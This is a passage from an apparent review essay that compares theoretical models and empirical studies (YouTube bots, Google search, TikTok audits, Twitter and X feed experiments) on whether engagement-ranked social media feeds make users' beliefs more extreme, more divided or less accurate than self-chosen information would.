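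More moreish content can be better for her if it is also more valuable. If v rises by 0.04 for every 0.1 increase in p, her gain grows from 3 to 4 as p goes from 0 to 0.5, and visits get longer as well. Beyond 0.5, her gain falls while visits keep getting longer. Visits are longest at a p of about 0.87, where she looks at more than sixteen items and again gains nothing. The platform therefore can't tell from the length of visits whether p is above or below the level where her gain peaks.

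Both theories can explain why people spend hours on a platform and feel they got little from it, but Kleinberg and colleagues explain this without referring to beliefs. Evidence that people regret their time on social media therefore does not show that their beliefs have become more extreme.

A timer could help distinguish the theories. Hébert and Zhong's voter would gain nothing from one, because at every moment staying is as good for her as leaving. Kleinberg and colleagues' user would welcome one. If p is 0.75, a timer that ended each visit when her interest ran out would raise her gain from 0 to 3.

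Neither theory fits all the evidence. Kleinberg and colleagues cite experiments in which people who were induced to stay off social media seemed no less happy, and some seemed happier. Both theories predict an average effect of zero for a platform at its limit. A real improvement is harder to explain, because both assume that users correctly predict the value of a visit and open the app only if that value is not negative. If people are better off without the app, they are probably misjudging its value in advance.

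Hébert and Zhong's result can hold even when users misjudge how useful information is. In the 2024 version, they note that the value a user places on information could come from such mistaken beliefs. A voter who exaggerates what is at stake will wait for stronger signals, but the comparison still holds if the benchmark voter makes the same mistake.

A user's mistake about how the platform selects content is more serious. The voter who is 92% sure is right 92% of the time only because she reads the signals correctly. If the platform's signals were right only 73% of the time and she trusted them just as much, she would still be 92% sure but wrong in 27% of cases instead of 8%. Few people know how their feed works, so the assumption that users understand the selection is probably the least realistic one, and also the one that makes the platform look most benign.

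### How well people choose for themselves

The benchmark voter picks the best possible information and stops gathering it at the right moment. If real people choose badly, comparing them with her overstates what they lose when a platform chooses for them.

Choosing well among slanted sources is difficult even in simple cases. Che and Mierendorff's outlets slant their coverage by endorsing their own side unless they have proof against it. Outlets can also slant by omission, publishing any proof they find for their own side and nothing else. The example is again a voter who gives A a probability of 0.7 and has time for one outlet, which has an 85% chance of finding whatever proof it would publish.

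| How the outlets slant their coverage | Wrong votes after reading her own side's outlet | Wrong votes after reading the other side's outlet |
|---|---|---|
| They endorse their own side unless they have proof against it | 4.5% | 10.5% |
| They publish only proof in favour of their own side | 10.5% | 4.5% |

The better choice of outlet in the first case is the worse one in the second. If a reader leans towards A and her own side's outlet has nothing to report, she takes that as evidence against A and switches to B, although A may well be better. If she reads the other side's outlet and it has nothing to report, she becomes surer of A and is usually right. A fixed rule such as "read your own side" or "always hear the other side" will therefore be wrong about as often as the kind of slant changes.

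*How Do People Choose Between Biased Information Sources?* (Charness, Oprea and Yuksel, 2021) tested this in a laboratory. Participants chose between two sources with opposite biases, then guessed which of two states was true. The experimenters varied the type of bias, so the source leaning towards a participant's prior was sometimes more informative and sometimes less. Many participants followed a fixed rule regardless, more often seeking confirmation than contradiction. The task was abstract and gave them no reason to prefer either answer, so political loyalty cannot explain the pattern. Their answers to follow-up questions suggested that they reasoned wrongly about which source was more informative.

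People also misjudge how much information is worth. In Ambuehl and Li's experiment (*Belief Updating and the Demand for Information*, 2018), participants undervalued better signals but especially liked signals that might make them certain. The first error would lead the voter to stop gathering information too early, and the second would lead them to stop too late.

In Hébert and Zhong's example, a user who chooses her own information can make fairly large errors about when to stop and still do better than she would on the platform. As long as she uses her full capacity, she gains something by stopping at any belief between 0.5 and 0.924, while the platform leaves her with no gain. If she read until she was certain, she would lose 0.39 and end up with a more extreme belief than the platform would have given her.

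Bad choices of source do more harm, because they slow her learning. If they halved her learning speed and she still read until her belief reached 0.731, her gain would fall from 0.24 to 0.02. She would then lose almost nothing by letting the platform choose, and she would vote correctly 92% of the time instead of 73%.

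## Models in which ranking by engagement drives users apart

Hébert and Zhong's platform deals with each user separately, and what one user reads or shares does not change what another sees. Its users end up with more extreme beliefs, but in the population of identical voters they disagree less often than in the benchmark.

Models that predict division make further assumptions. Users may start with different views, what some users share may determine what others see, users' opinions may shift toward what the feed shows them, or authors may adapt their posts to the ranking. Most of this research compares one way of ranking with another, rather than comparing a feed with information that users choose for themselves.

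### Users who start from different views

In *Getting the Agent to Wait*, Saeedi, Shen and Shourideh (2024) study a platform that earns more the longer a user stays, and whose operators may have a different prior from hers. In their main case, both sides know that they disagree, and neither treats the other's view as evidence. The user has no limit on how fast she can learn, so she would learn the truth at once if she chose her own information, and any delay is due to the platform.

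Suppose a voter thinks there is a 70% chance that policy A is better than policy B, while the platform's operators think the chance is 50%. The platform can promise that if A is better, it will show her proof in the next period with 40% probability. She then thinks she has a 28% chance of seeing proof (0.7 × 0.4), while the operators think they have only a 20% chance of having to show it and losing her (0.5 × 0.4). If the platform made the same promise about B, she would think she had only a 12% chance of seeing proof, but the operators would still expect a 20% chance of losing her. Promising proof of A therefore gives her more reason to keep waiting, at the same risk to the platform. Saeedi and colleagues call this strategy *catering to the bias*.

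Catering either makes the voter certain of what she already believed or moves her towards the middle. She knows that she might have seen proof if A were better, so each period without proof makes her less sure of A. After one such period, her belief that A is better falls from 0.7 to 0.58.

How long the platform caters to the user's bias depends on which of them is more patient. If the user is more patient, the platform always caters to her bias. It first reveals nothing, then releases proof for her side at random moments, and finally reveals the truth if the other side is right. If the platform is more patient, it caters to her bias only when the two priors are far enough apart. Once her belief reaches a certain point, the platform releases proof for both sides at the same constant rate, so her belief stays still until proof arrives, as under Hébert and Zhong's dilution. Unlike their platform,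 this one often needs to commit to its plan.

Suppose that A is better, that half of all voters start with a belief of 0.70 that A is better and half with a belief of 0.30, and that the platform promises each half proof of its own view on the terms above. After one period, 40% of A's supporters are certain that A is better, and the rest have fallen to 0.58. B's supporters have seen no proof of B, so their belief in A has risen to 0.42. The gap between the two groups' average beliefs shrinks from 0.40 to 0.33, but the variance of beliefs among all voters grows from 0.040 to 0.049 because only some of them now know the answer.

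The division is also temporary, because users with a personalised feed leave only once they know the truth, unless they leave for an unrelated reason. Saeedi and colleagues add such chance departures and compare personalised news with news that is the same for everyone, as in the mass media. The shared news has to keep the attention of two groups with different priors at once. It arrives faster but is less conclusive, because the platform may let one group leave partly informed while it keeps the other. Beliefs polarise in both cases, and personalisation does not clearly increase the polarisation.

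So differing priors can divide users, but this model gives little support to the idea that tailoring news to each user's bias makes the division worse. In both cases, the platform is trying to hold people's attention. If users in this model could choose their own information, they would all know the truth and agree.

### Users who share more when their views are extreme

*Ranking for engagement* (Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, 2026) starts from data on Facebook users, in which people with strong political views account for a large part of the political news shared. A ranking that rewards sharing therefore gives these people more influence over what everyone else sees.

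In one model, users want to know a number, such as the net benefit of a vaccine. Each user starts with her own rough estimate, and each news item contains another. Both kinds of estimate follow a bell curve centred on the truth, so the available content isn't biased towards either side or the extremes.

A user looks at a ranked list that shows only which side each item is on. She is more likely to click on items near the top, and most users prefer items from their own side. After reading an item she may like or share it, which Germano and colleagues call a *highlight*. She does so only if its estimate is within half a standard deviation of her own and she is an active user. In the simplest version of their formula, the chance that she is active depends on her distance d from the middle, in standard deviations:

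chance of being active = 1 − e^(−d²/2)

This is zero for someone exactly in the middle, 39% at one standard deviation and 86% at two.

The platform ranks items by popularity. Each click adds 1 to an item's popularity, and each highlight adds a further η (eta). On average, a click on an item is therefore worth

1 + η × (expected highlights per click)

The next table applies this formula with η = 100 and compares active extremes with a case in which 30% of users are active whatever their views. It leaves out people's preference for their own side, which would give items away from the truth a further advantage.

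| Distance of the item from the truth, in standard deviations | Popularity per click if extreme users share more | Popularity per click if everyone shares equally |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 12.5 |
| 1 | 9.4 | 8.3 |
| 2 | 5.9 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 1.6 | 1.2 |

When extreme users share more, the ranking favours fairly extreme items over both accurate and outlandish ones. The most popular items are a little over one standard deviation from the truth. Accurate items appeal to the largest group of users, but those users rarely share. For items three standard deviations from the truth, nearly all the users with similar views are keen to share, but hardly any users hold such views.

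Popular items move up the list, more people click on them, and some of those people share them. In simulations, raising η from 0 to 100 increases the average distance between the truth and the items people click on from 2.4 to 3.6, and increases a measure of the gap between what the two sides read from 1.8 to 2.8. Germano and colleagues call the first effect *crowding out the truth*. They also prove that a higher η increases engagement, misinformation and polarisation. The proof assumes that an item's average rank improves linearly with its expected popularity, an assumption their simulations support.

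The size of the effect is less certain than its direction, because it depends on how strongly people favour the top of the list. In the published formula, the top item gets less than twice as many clicks as an equally appealing item at the bottom. A preference that weak could raise the average distance only from 2.4 to about 3. The working-paper version (Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, 2025) has a steeper rule, in which the advantage multiplies with each position. The simulated rise to 3.6 appears to require a similarly steep rule.

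The result also depends on who shares. When everyone is equally likely to share, a higher η still increases engagement, but it reduces both misinformation and polarisation, because most users hold views near the truth and their highlights move accurate items up the ranking. In the Facebook data, users at the extremes share heavily on politics and national news, but not on sport, entertainment or travel. A ranking formula that helps people find a good restaurant could therefore still mislead them about a vaccine.

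When ranking is personalised so that one side's highlights and clicks count for less in the other side's ranking, each side reads more of its own content, and polarisation and engagement both rise. Misinformation hardly changes because the changes offset each other. For example, left-leaning users read fewer inaccurate items from the right, but right-leaning users read more of them.

The comparison case here is a ranking that counts only clicks (η = 0), which may come fairly close to self-chosen information but is not the same. In this case, the items people click roughly mirror the pool. The 1.8 gap between the two sides' reading comes mostly from their own preference for like-minded items, so nearly two-thirds of the gap at η = 100 would exist without any reward for sharing. But these users click by a fixed rule of thumb, whereas the benchmark voter picks whatever would most improve her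 vote.

Germano and colleagues suggest taxing platforms for each highlight, which would make a high η less profitable. By contrast, a flat percentage tax on advertising revenue need not change what the platform does in Saeedi and colleagues' model, because the plan that keeps users longest still earns the most after tax.

Germano and colleagues also looked for the effect in survey data. In January 2018, Facebook introduced an update called "Meaningful Social Interactions", which gave more weight to shares and reactions and less to clicks, corresponding to a higher η in the model. Using interviews with 26,558 Italians from June 2017 to June 2018, the researchers compared people who used the internet to help form their political opinions with people who did not. Before the update, 36% of respondents placed themselves outside the moderate centre. Afterwards, this share rose by about five percentage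 points more among the internet users, and the difference was clear from the third month onwards. Affective polarisation also rose more among them. American surveys that recorded Facebook use gave similar results.

The Italian survey did not ask about Facebook, so internet use has to serve as a proxy for Facebook use. Italy also held a general election in March 2018. If the campaign affected people who follow politics online differently from those who watch it on television, it would produce the same pattern without any change in the ranking.

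### A live test of popularity ranking

D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues, including Germano and Gómez, tested the mechanism with real readers in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2026). They recruited Americans online and showed them lists of ten articles about the same event, with two articles from each of five positions ranging from extreme left to extreme right. The topics were gender policies, vaccination, immigration and climate change. Participants stated their own position on the topic, clicked on one article, read as much of it as they wanted, and said whether they would like or share it on social media.

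The first experiment, with 432 participants, showed articles in random order to measure how people click and share. Each step up the list made an article about 9% more likely to get a click, so the top article was roughly twice as likely to be clicked as the bottom one. People at the extremes chose articles matching their own position about one and a half times as often as they would have by chance, and centrists about twice as often. After reading, about half of those at either extreme said they would like or share the article, compared with 30–40% of moderates and centrists. This supports the assumption that extreme users share more, but the difference is much smaller than in Germano and colleagues' formula, where people exactly in the middle never share.

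A small difference in highlights can change the ranking when each highlight earns many points. Suppose a centrist article gets 12 clicks and 4 highlights, and an extreme one gets 10 clicks and 5 highlights. The centrist article ranks higher on clicks alone, but if each click is worth one point and each highlight adds 100, the extreme article leads by 510 to 412.

D'Ignazi and colleagues then simulated the whole loop. In each run, 250 artificial users arrived one after another, behaved like the participants in the first experiment, and changed the ranking for those who came later. The rule for updating an article's popularity has two settings:

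points from a click = 1, or 1 + η if the user also highlights the article

points in another group's ranking = (1 − λ) × the points above

The groups in this model are left, centre and right, and λ (lambda) is the degree of personalisation. At λ = 0 everyone sees the same list, and at λ = 1 each group's list ignores what the other groups do. The team ran 1,000 simulations for each combination of settings. Raising either λ or the reward for highlights made the average clicked article more extreme and widened the gap between what left- and right-leaning users clicked on. Personalisation had the stronger effect on the gap. Full personalisation with no reward for highlights polarised clicks more than a large reward with no personalisation. In this model, letting other groups' clicks count towards each group's ranking narrows the gap more than removing the reward for highlights.

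The second experiment put 1,534 people into this loop. Some saw a shared ranking based on clicks alone, and others saw a fully personalised ranking with 100 extra points for each highlight. Each combination of topic and ranking type had three separate runs, and each run included the choices of about 253 participants. The table gives the articles' average position in the list, where 1 is the top.

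| Ranking and audience | Extreme left | Moderate left | Centre | Moderate right | Extreme right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks only, everyone | 6.0 | 4.7 | 2.4 | 6.7 | 7.7 |
| Personalised with rewards, left-leaning users | 4.1 | 3.3 | 3.9 | 7.6 | 8.7 |
| Personalised with rewards, centrists | 5.9 | 6.1 | 3.1 | 5.7 | 6.6 |
| Personalised with rewards, right-leaning users | 7.7 | 7.0 | 5.5 | 4.0 | 3.2 |

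With the personalised ranking, left- and right-leaning users clicked on extreme articles from their own side about 20% more, and on centrist articles about 15–20% less. Centrists' clicks did not change significantly. Clicks became more extreme on all four topics, though the change was not significant for climate change. The gap between the two sides grew significantly on every topic except gender policies.

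The comparison ranking, which ordered articles by clicks, itself strongly favoured centrist articles. In a random order, each kind of article would have an average position of 5.5. Ranking by clicks raised centrist articles to 2.4, probably because centrists chose them so consistently while the other groups' favourites competed with one another. For right-leaning users, the personalised ranking returned centrist articles to 5.5. Some of the measured effect therefore comes from removing the advantage that click ranking gave them, and a comparison with a random list would probably have shown a smaller drop in centrist reading.

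The experiment changed personalisation and the reward for highlights together, so only the simulations can separate their effects. With three runs per condition on each topic, it also has little power to rule out differences between runs, although the results held when the team grouped up to 50 consecutive clicks together. The team measured clicks and did not ask participants whether the article had changed their beliefs.

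### Opinions that follow the feed

Users' views stay fixed in both of these popularity models. Clicks affect the ranking, which in turn affects later clicks. Users' opinions can drift apart only if reading changes them and the feed responds to the change.

A simple rule shows what this requires. Put opinions on a scale from −2 (extreme left) to 2 (extreme right), and suppose that each item moves a reader a tenth of the way towards its own position:

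new opinion = old opinion + 0.1 × (position of the item − old opinion)

If the feed shows a reader only items that match her opinion exactly, an opinion that starts at 1 stays at 1 however much she reads. An echo chamber in this strict sense keeps people apart but doesn't drive them further apart. Opinions diverge only if the feed shows items that are more extreme than the reader's own opinion. The table shows the opinion of a reader who starts at 1 and whose feed shows items 30% further from the centre than her current opinion. In the last two rows, items from the centre randomly replace some of these.

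| What the feed shows | Average opinion after 10 items |
|---|---|
| Items that match her opinion | 1.00 |
| Items 30% further out | 1.34 |
| The same, with 10% of items from the centre | 1.18 |
| The same, with 25% of items from the centre | 0.98 |

Someone who started at −1 would move just as far in the other direction, so without any centrist items the gap between the two would grow from 2 to 2.7. If a quarter of the items came from the centre, the gap would shrink slightly. It would stay the same if the centrist share were 0.3 ÷ 1.3, or 23%. That share depends only on how far out the other items are. A reader who is easier to sway drifts faster, but the same share of centrist items stops the drift.

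The rule and the 30% are both assumptions. The rule also contradicts how Hébert and Zhong's user learns. She would know that the feed always shows her something more extreme than her own view and would correct for it, as the voter does with a slanted outlet, so her view would not drift. This kind of polarisation therefore requires users who do not make this correction.

It also assumes that centrist items pull people towards the centre. D'Ignazi and colleagues cite evidence that contact with opposing views can increase hostility instead. If some readers move away from an item they dislike, adding diversity could make the division worse.

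The second experiment gives mixed evidence on whether real feeds show people items more extreme than their own views. The right-leaning group's list put extreme articles above moderate ones (3.2 against 4.0), so a moderate in that group saw the extreme articles first. The left-leaning group's list put moderate articles above extreme ones (3.3 against 4.1).

### Authors who learn what spreads

All the models so far either treat the pool of content as fixed or let the platform create any signal. But people write most of what appears in a feed, and they can see which of their posts do well. In the example with X's weights, the argumentative post outranked the pleasant one, so an author who wants an audience would learn to write argumentative posts.

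In *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, Clementson (2026) argues that people who post learn which messages engagement ranking rewards and go on to produce them, which gradually changes the supply of information, including misinformation, for everyone. Clementson calls engagement ranking a *selection environment*. The piece is a commentary, so it proposes a mechanism but does not estimate its size.

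If the mechanism is strong, it limits what researchers can learn from comparing feeds. Suppose they give some users a chronological feed and leave others with the ranked one. Both groups still read posts by authors who have spent years learning what the ranking rewards. The two groups might end up with the same opinions even if ranking had made both of them more hostile or worse informed. Clementson uses this point to explain how ranking could have weak short-term effects on users yet seriously harm the wider supply of information. Germano and colleagues similarly point out that, in their own mechanism, changing a few users' feeds leaves everyone else's likes and shares as they were.

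The argument does not imply that a large effect exists whenever an experiment finds none. An experiment that cannot detect a change in what authors post is not evidence that the change happened. Showing that it happened would require comparing what authors post before and after a platform changes its ranking.

The supply argument does not predict polarisation by itself either, because what authors learn depends on who rewards them. If people with extreme views share the most, authors learn to write for them. On topics where everyone shares equally, Germano and colleagues' model would reward accurate posts, giving authors a reason to write more of them.

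A change in supply would also hurt people who choose their own information. Someone who turns off the ranking and picks every account herself can still only choose from what people write. The benchmark voter avoids this problem only because any signal she can process is available to her. So in practice, the gap between a feed and self-chosen information might be small because ranking has lowered the quality of both.

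### Extremity, dispersion and error

The table compares the predictions and results for each named model. "More" and "less" refer to the comparison case in the second column.

| Source | Comparison case | Extremity | Division between people | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hébert and Zhong | Information that users choose themselves | More extreme beliefs | Fewer disagreements; dispersion can rise or fall | Less |
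| Saeedi and colleagues, personalised news | The same news for everyone, from a platform with the same aim | Users more often leave certain | No clear difference | Less |
| Germano and colleagues, higher reward for highlights | A ranking by clicks alone | Items read are further from the middle | The two sides' reading is further apart | More |
| D'Ignazi and colleagues, personalised ranking with rewards | A shared ranking by clicks alone | More clicks on extreme articles | The two sides' clicks are further apart on most topics | Not measured |

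Only Hébert and Zhong compare an engagement-maximising platform with users who choose their own information as well as they can, and their model does not cover division. The popularity models explain division, but they show only that one ranking divides people's reading more than another. Neither result establishes that engagement-maximising feeds divide people more than people's own choices would.

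The models disagree most sharply about how accurate users' beliefs are. In an earlier version of their paper, Hébert and Zhong describe users who "overdose information", which makes them right more often. In the model by Germano and colleagues, users read items that are further from the truth. Both groups could look equally extreme in a survey that asked only how strongly people hold their opinions. Questions with known answers would distinguish the two accounts, because heavy users of a feed should be confident and usually correct under the first, but further from the truth than people with a plainer ranking under the second.

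## How much of what people see is the platform's choice and how much their own

In Hébert and Zhong's model, the platform chooses every item and the user decides only when to stop. On real platforms, users also choose whom to follow, what to search for and which items to open. The more these choices determine what they read, the closer they already are to the benchmark of users who choose their own information, and the less difference the feed can make.

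Users seem to choose only a small part of what they see on the largest platforms, though the figures on where content comes from are indirect evidence. *The Missing Link*, an article on institutions that could improve online content, reports that only 7% of content on Instagram and 17% on Facebook comes from a user's connections. IPPR's *Revealed*, a summary of a British think tank's research, reports twice as much content from strangers as from friends and family. But content from strangers can also reflect a user's choices, since someone who watches only cooking videos will get cooking videos from strangers. We would need to know what the same person would have seen if they had followed only the recommendations, or only their own wishes, to separate the platform's influence from theirs.

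### Bots that copy a YouTube viewer

Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) made the first of these comparisons in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*. They picked 125 viewing histories of 120 videos each from the browsing records of 87,988 Americans between October 2021 and December 2022. Of the 125 histories, 32 were centrist and 93 came from a far-right group that made up about 1% of all histories.

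For each history, four bots logged in to YouTube and watched the same first 60 videos, so the recommender had the same information about all of them. One bot then watched the next 60 videos that the real person had watched. Another always took the top recommendation beside the current video. The last two picked at random, one from the top 30 videos in that sidebar and one from the top 15 on the home page. The quantity of interest is

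gap = partisanship of the user's videos − partisanship of the videos a recommendation-following bot watched

Each channel has a partisanship score, which is positive for channels on the right. The scores have an average of zero and a standard deviation of 0.08. A positive gap means the user went further right than the recommendations would have taken her.

The gap was small for centrists but positive for far-right viewers, and it grew with the amount of far-right content in their history. Each extra far-right video among the first 60 widened it by 0.002 to 0.003, so 20 more would add at least half a standard deviation. The gap hardly changed over the next 60 videos, so the bots did not move towards the extremes as they kept clicking. A smaller test with far-left viewers gave similar results.

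Earlier research had found that people who watch several far-right videos in a row go on to watch more of them. Hosseinmardi and colleagues tested whether the recommender was responsible by comparing real users with bots that had watched the same run of videos. The users then went on to more partisan videos than the bots did, so a change in the users' interests is a more likely explanation than the recommender.

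The team also tested how fast YouTube adapts when a viewer's habits change. Bots with one of 44 far-right histories switched to a centrist viewer's history. Far-right videos almost disappeared from the sidebar within 30 to 40 videos. The home page became neutral on average after about 30 videos, but it still occasionally showed far-right videos after 90, and a longer far-right history slowed the change.

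These results count against the idea that YouTube's recommender pulls people to extremes they would not otherwise reach. They are weaker evidence about how much it helps people who are already looking for extreme content. If one of 15 videos is far-right, a bot picking at random will open it about 7% of the time, but a viewer who wants it can open it on every visit. The real user also saw recommendations throughout, so her history doesn't record unaided choice. The findings apply to desktop viewing after 2019, when YouTube changed its system to recommend less borderline content, and nobody can rerun the experiment on the older version.

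### Results shown and results followed on Google

Search engine users choose their own topics. In *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search*, Robertson, Green and colleagues (2022) asked American volunteers to install a browser extension that saved the results Google showed them. They compared these with the results the volunteers followed and with all the news sites the volunteers visited, whether through Google or not. They collected search results from 276 people around the 2018 election and 459 in 2020, and wider browsing records from 333 and 688 people in those periods.

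Each news site's score runs from −1, if only Democrats shared its links on Twitter, to 1, if only Republicans did. The table shows the gap between strong Republicans and strong Democrats on this scale.

| | 2018 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Results that Google showed | 0.062 | 0.037 |
| Results that people followed | 0.106 | 0.096 |
| All news sites that people visited | 0.206 | 0.134 |

The two groups saw similar search results. In 2020, the difference in political lean between their results was roughly the difference between *The Washington Post* and *The New York Times*, while the difference across all their site visits matched the one between Fox News and Breitbart. Much of the small difference in results came from what people searched for and from characteristics such as age. Visits to unreliable news sites were rare, and about 12% of participants accounted for 90% of them in both years.

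Robertson and colleagues conclude that users' own choices matter more than Google's ranking. That seems right for Google. The last row of the table is harder to interpret. People reach many news sites through links on Facebook or Twitter, so a visit counted here as their own choice may have started in another company's ranked feed. The study also included only people willing to let researchers record their browsing, and it covered only desktop computers and the first page of results.

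### Short videos

TikTok's For You feed is much closer to the platform in the model. It plays one video after another and gives the viewer little control over what comes next. In *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (2026), Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues tested the feed with automated accounts in New York, Texas and Georgia. Each partisan account spent a day watching up to 400 videos that favoured one party, then six days watching up to 1,200 videos from the For You feed. The team completed 323 such runs over 27 weeks and collected more than 280,000 recommendations.

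The Democratic and Republican accounts did not receive feeds that mirrored each other, as they should have if TikTok treated the parties alike. Republican accounts got about 11.5% more content that agreed with their side, and Democratic accounts got about 7.5% more content from the opposing side. Most of that opposing content attacked Democrats. Democratic accounts received attacks on their own party at a rate of 14.2%, compared with 5.8% for Republican accounts.

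Even if videos attacking Democrats got more likes, popularity would not fully explain the skew. The team built 48 models of what TikTok would recommend based only on likes, comments, plays, follower counts and similar figures, and the actual skew was substantially larger than these models predicted. They could not tell whether the rest came from TikTok's ranking rules, the supply of videos or something else. They also classified only the 23% of distinct videos for which they had transcripts.

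The share of political videos jumped after the first day and then declined over the week, though it stayed higher than for accounts with no political training. On both sides, accounts created closer to the election received more one-sided feeds than those created earlier.

Studies that use bots can show that a platform selects content unevenly. Bots have no preferences, though, so showing that people would have chosen differently requires asking people.

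### Posts that users say they want

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) recruited 806 Twitter users in February 2023 and collected two sets of posts for each: the first ten in the ranked feed, and the ten newest from accounts the user followed. The users then rated all the posts in random order, without being told which feed they came from. For each post, they said whether they wanted to see posts like it on Twitter. The table shows how the ranked posts differed from the chronological ones, in standard deviations.

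| Measure | Ranked feed compared with chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all posts | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political posts | +0.75 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants such posts, all posts | +0.06 |
| Reader wants such posts, political posts | −0.18 |

Twitter's ranked feed was slightly better than the chronological feed at finding posts people wanted, but worse at finding political posts they wanted. Twitter's own experiments had shown that people spend more time on the platform with the ranked feed. What keeps users on the platform therefore differs, at least partly, from what they say they want.

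Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the same posts. They scored each post 1 if the user wanted more like it, 0 if she was indifferent and −1 if she did not want more, and the ten highest-scoring posts made up her *stated-preference* feed. This is the closest researchers have come to observing content that users choose for themselves.

The alternative feed contained less anger, partisanship and hostility than the engagement-ranked feed. But almost all of the drop in hostility came from showing fewer posts that attacked the reader's own side. Posts attacking the other side were about as common as before. Similarly, the feed was less partisan almost entirely because it contained fewer posts from the other side. As an invented example, suppose a ranked feed has five political posts from the reader's side, three from the other side and two moderate ones. If two of the opposing posts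 are removed, the share from the reader's side rises from 50% to 63%.

People who choose for themselves may get a feed that is more pleasant but also more one-sided. The study found no significant difference between the engagement-ranked and stated-preference feeds in how readers felt about either party after reading the posts, so self-chosen posts did not measurably reduce affective polarisation compared with the ranked feed.

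A small change to how the feed broke ties removed much of the trade-off. Posts could receive only three possible scores, so many tied, and the original feed ordered tied posts at random. When the team ranked the non-hostile ones first instead, the feed showed far fewer hostile posts without showing more posts from the reader's own side.

It is uncertain how far this applies to a full platform, because the stated-preference feed could draw on only about twenty posts, half of which Twitter's engagement ranking had already selected. Users might welcome civil posts from the other side if the pool contained any. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general.

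Asking people about one post at a time may also miss what they want from a feed as a whole, since a reader can want some opposing views in her feed without wanting any particular post that expresses them. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), a study of young adults, found that participants considered the diversity and balance of the whole feed when they described an ideal one.

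A larger difference from the benchmark is that Milli and colleagues asked people what they wanted to see, not what would help them decide. In the benchmark, the voter who leans 60:40 towards policy A chooses information that has a 28% chance of turning her towards B, because the possibility of changing her mind makes it useful.

### Which values X promotes

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared X's ranking with what its users say they care about. The study measured 19 basic values from a standard psychological theory, such as caring, tradition and obedience to rules. It did not measure anger, although 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) presented the result as evidence about posts that make people angry.

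In September and October 2024, 715 American X users, matched to the population on ethnicity, gender and party, reported their values and installed a browser extension that recorded their feeds. A language model labelled the values each post expressed. Researchers then estimated which values made a post from an account the person followed more likely to appear in the ranked For You feed. Posts about tradition, security and rules were more likely to appear, while posts about caring and concern for others were less likely to.

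To see whether this suited the users, the team ranked the 19 values by their importance to each person and correlated that ranking with the order in which X promoted them. A correlation of 1 would mean identical orders, 0 no relation and −1 opposite orders. They did the same for the posts that users liked, reposted or replied to within a day.

| Correlation with the user's own values | Democrats | Republicans |
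|---|---|---|
| Posts from accounts they follow | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Posts that the ranking promotes | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Posts they liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts they reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts they replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

People follow accounts that share their values, but the ranking then favours posts from those accounts that fit those values less well. The mismatch is much larger for Democrats than for Republicans. In a repeat of the study, it was again clear for Democrats (a correlation of −0.20), while the correlation for Republicans was slightly positive (0.04). Participants from both parties thought the ranking matched their values better than it did.

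Epstein and colleagues suggest that replies are the cause. People reply partly to argue, and X's 2023 code gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. If Democrats argue with posts that offend their values, X shows them more such posts, and they argue with those too.

This explanation fits the numbers, but the evidence for it is thin. The data on individual behaviour come from 961 likes, reposts and replies by 149 people. Replies made up 6.8% of engagement, which would be about 65 across both parties. The mismatch could also arise without such a loop. If the ranking promoted tradition and rule-following to everyone, the mismatch would be larger for people who valued them less, whatever they replied to. Epstein and colleagues say the mechanism still needs a causal test.

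Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), the university's own account of the research, overstates the findings when it says that users engage more with content they disagree with. Likes and reposts made up more than 90% of engagement, and on average both went to posts that matched users' values.

The ranking has since changed. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, told critics in August 2026 that predicting replies had been the largest source of such posts. In a statement 404 Media added to its article, Bier said that X had given predicted replies to friends' posts a fifteenfold boost the month before, and that this had cut "ragebait" by an order of magnitude.

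Some of the same researchers also let people rank their own feeds. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2026), Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues gave X users a slider for each of the 19 values and reordered their posts to match. The new order was almost unrelated to X's. The average correlation was 0.06, so two posts picked at random appeared in the same order in both feeds only about 53% of the time. But participants did not always recognise the feed based on their own settings. They could identify it 73% of the time when they had set one value, and only 62% when they had set several.

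### What people say about ranked feeds

When asked about feeds in general, more Americans prefer chronological ones (46%) than algorithmic ones (26%), according to a 2026 poll reported in YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm*. Among the heaviest users of social media, 44% prefer algorithmic feeds and 38% prefer chronological ones. Sky TG24's *Feed social* (2026) adds that the preference for chronological order depends strongly on age.

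Sky TG24 interprets the poll as a sign that frequent users adapt to the algorithm and learn to like it. It is equally possible that people who like ranked feeds spend more time on them and people who don't have left. A single poll can't distinguish these explanations. If users adapt, the platform has shaped the preference that would justify its ranking, rather than giving its heaviest users what they already wanted.

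The answers also depend on how the question is asked. In an earlier poll, YouGov asked people to rate each way of ordering posts separately, and 76% called chronological order a good idea, while 48% said the same of algorithmic order. The two figures add up to 124%, so at least 24% of respondents approved of both. Many people apparently want a ranked feed for some purposes and a chronological one for others, which can't be seen in their answers when they have to choose only one.

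### Why clicks cannot settle the question

A click shows only which item on the screen a user chose, and the screen may not have included what she would have chosen for herself. This limits what researchers can learn from clicks about her preferences, even though platforms have far more data on clicks than on opinions and economists usually trust what people do over what they say.

The voter who starts at 50:50 stays almost four times as long with the platform as in the benchmark. Her record shows only that staying was no worse for her than leaving, although anyone who looked at it would conclude that the feed suits her very well. It doesn't show what she would have gained by choosing her own information, because she could never choose the benchmark's signals.

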